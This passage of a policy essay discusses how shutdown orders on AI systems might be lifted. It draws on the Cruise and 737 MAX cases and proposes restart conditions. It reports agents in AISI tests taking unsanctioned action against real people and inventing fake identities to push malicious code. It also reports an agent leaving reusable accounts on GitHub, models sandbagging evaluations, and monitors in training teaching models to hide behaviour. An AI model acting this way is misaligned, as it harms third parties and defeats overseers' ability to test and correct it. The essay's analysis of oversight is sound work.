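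Within about two weeks of the suspension, Cruise recalled 950 cars for new software meant to keep a car still after such a crash. Engineers can test a repair like that by replaying the crash in simulation. But the case against Cruise had also come to include doubts about whether its reports were trustworthy, which no software update could resolve. Cruise never resumed driverless service in California, and General Motors, its majority owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

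Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver during the suspension, so it could gather evidence. By contrast, the June order barred some of Anthropic's staff from Fable 5 until the controls ended on 30 June, even though the company was repairing that model's safeguards.

### Why an AI system is harder to clear

Investigators may not find a single cause. AISI stopped its own tests on 28 July after agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented fake identities to push malicious code into an open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* lists several contributing factors, including a very hard task, open internet access, no instruction ruling out such behaviour, and a faulty prompt that sometimes made the task look impossible by the intended route. Correcting the prompt wouldn't have been enough, because some agents misbehaved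 even when they had the instructions they needed.

OpenAI likewise concluded that the Hugging Face break-in was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as intended) as of security, according to CyberScoop. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that experts put the cost of the investigation's computing alone at between $4 million and $15 million.

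When the cause is uncertain, the decision to restart has to rely more on tests of behaviour, and these can miss rare failures. Nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, or about 21%. If AISI changed its set-up and then saw 20 clean runs, the change probably helped, because a 21% failure rate would produce that result only about 1% of the time. Ruling out rare failures takes many more runs. A tester needs about 3,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 goes wrong. Even then, a service with a million sessions a day could have nearly 1,000 failures a day, so somebody has to keep monitoring the system after the restart, however good the test.

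Retraining a model to remove one behaviour can change weights throughout the model and may alter other behaviours, so test results from before the repair may no longer hold. Adding a classifier outside the model leaves the weights unchanged, so earlier tests of the model remain valid. But the model keeps its dangerous abilities, and safety then depends on the classifier working.

Using a monitor in training can also make the test it was meant to support unreliable, because a model rewarded for not setting off the monitor may learn to hide its behaviour instead of changing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company modified for this reason before using it in training.

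A model may behave differently if it suspects a test. Perez cites work by Teun van der Weij and colleagues showing that language models can deliberately underperform on evaluations. In the July incidents, models sometimes mistook the real world for a simulation. Anthropic told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*) that Mythos 5 kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that their actions were real. A model that behaves badly because it thinks nothing is at stake might behave well in real use, or it might again mistake the real world for a simulation.

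Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and lowered emissions to pass them, which researchers exposed by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI model may also behave differently when tested. Checking for this means comparing its test results with records of real use from before the shutdown, then monitoring how it behaves with a small group of real users before restoring access for everyone.

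Finally, the faulty version may still exist. A cloud company or a customer's product might keep using it, and nobody can recall published or stolen weights. The bill before the U.S. Congress would require a company to preserve a stopped model's weights. Investigators need them, but somebody then has to guard a copy of a system that the government considered dangerous. Agents can also leave things behind. One of AISI's agents posted instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what was left.

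### How developers restart their own work

AI companies have restarted systems after internal stops, and did so more methodically than officials acted in June. OpenAI paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company built new tests from those failures, improved the model, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Turning the incident into a test is a good rule for any restart, because it checks the repair against a real failure.

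After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed each type of research separately before letting it resume. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company moved safety research to the more secure systems first and held off on its largest planned training run until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs. Anthropic restarted most of its paused training in a similar way but kept some high-risk environments off until staff could review them by hand.

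In each case, though, the company that wanted to resume also judged whether it could. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

### Should a shutdown order expire?

The main argument for automatic expiry is that a shutdown can otherwise stay in force after it is no longer justified, because nobody has a reason to review it. Lutnick never had to renew the June order, but under a seven-day limit he would have had to defend it on the 19th and again on the 26th.

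An open-ended order also gives officials bargaining power, because a company losing money every day will agree to many conditions that have little to do with the danger. One of Anthropic's commitments covered future models, which had no bearing on whether Fable was safe to restart. The government could reply that the next model might have the same weakness, and that this was a sensible time to ask for the commitment.

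The case for indefinite suspension is that a fault can outlast any deadline set in advance. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 616 days. If the order had expired every week, the FAA would have had to renew it 87 times, and one missed deadline could have put an unrepaired aircraft back in service. A developer could also hand over evidence slowly until the order expired. A mistaken restart may do harm that no later order can reverse.

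A shutdown order that expires makes sense while the danger is unconfirmed, because the government has acted on suspicion and ought to find out quickly whether it was right. Once a test has confirmed a serious danger, it makes more sense for the system to stay off until the developer shows that the repair works.

Even then, the order should come up for review, at longer intervals. If the MAX order had lasted seven days at first, then been renewed for 30 days and after that for 90 days at a time, the FAA would have had to renew it eight times, which is manageable for an agency keeping a whole fleet on the ground.

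The remaining case is an official who never answers. Under the bill before Congress, if a company asks the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider and hears nothing for five days, the request counts as refused. Treating silence as permission would be reckless if the danger were confirmed. A better default would be to send an unanswered restart request to a second body, which would have to decide by a fixed date.

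### A minimal set of restart conditions

No source sets out a full restart rule for AI, but the cases suggest one:

1. The order names the danger, the exact version of the model and the services it covers. It lapses after seven days unless a test confirms the danger or the official gives reasons for needing more time. The developer's staff keep the access they need to investigate.
2. A named official decides on the restart, relying on testers who neither built the model nor ordered the shutdown. They need real access. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an outside evaluator, see records from beyond the period of its own July incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information.
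3. The developer reproduces the original failure, if it can, and shows that the repaired system no longer fails that way. The testers then try variations that the developer hasn't seen.
4. The developer reports what the repair costs users, including how many more harmless requests it blocks.
5. The developer accounts for every copy it controls, cuts off the faulty version everywhere, locks up the preserved weights and clears away anything its agents left behind.
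6. The system returns in stages, starting with users whom the developer can monitor closely and who lose most by waiting. The restart decision says what would stop it again.
7. The official answers a complete request within a fixed time, such as 14 days, and publishes the reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

No developer could prove that nobody will ever jailbreak its model, so a more realistic rule would require only that the repaired system give an attacker no significant help beyond what models already on sale provide. Somebody would have to define "significant". Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish the technical thresholds that concern it, which would give developers something to test against before a release as well as after a shutdown.

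Most of these steps are unnecessary if the alarm turns out to be false. If testers find no danger, the developer has nothing to repair, and the order should end that day without the developer having to promise anything.
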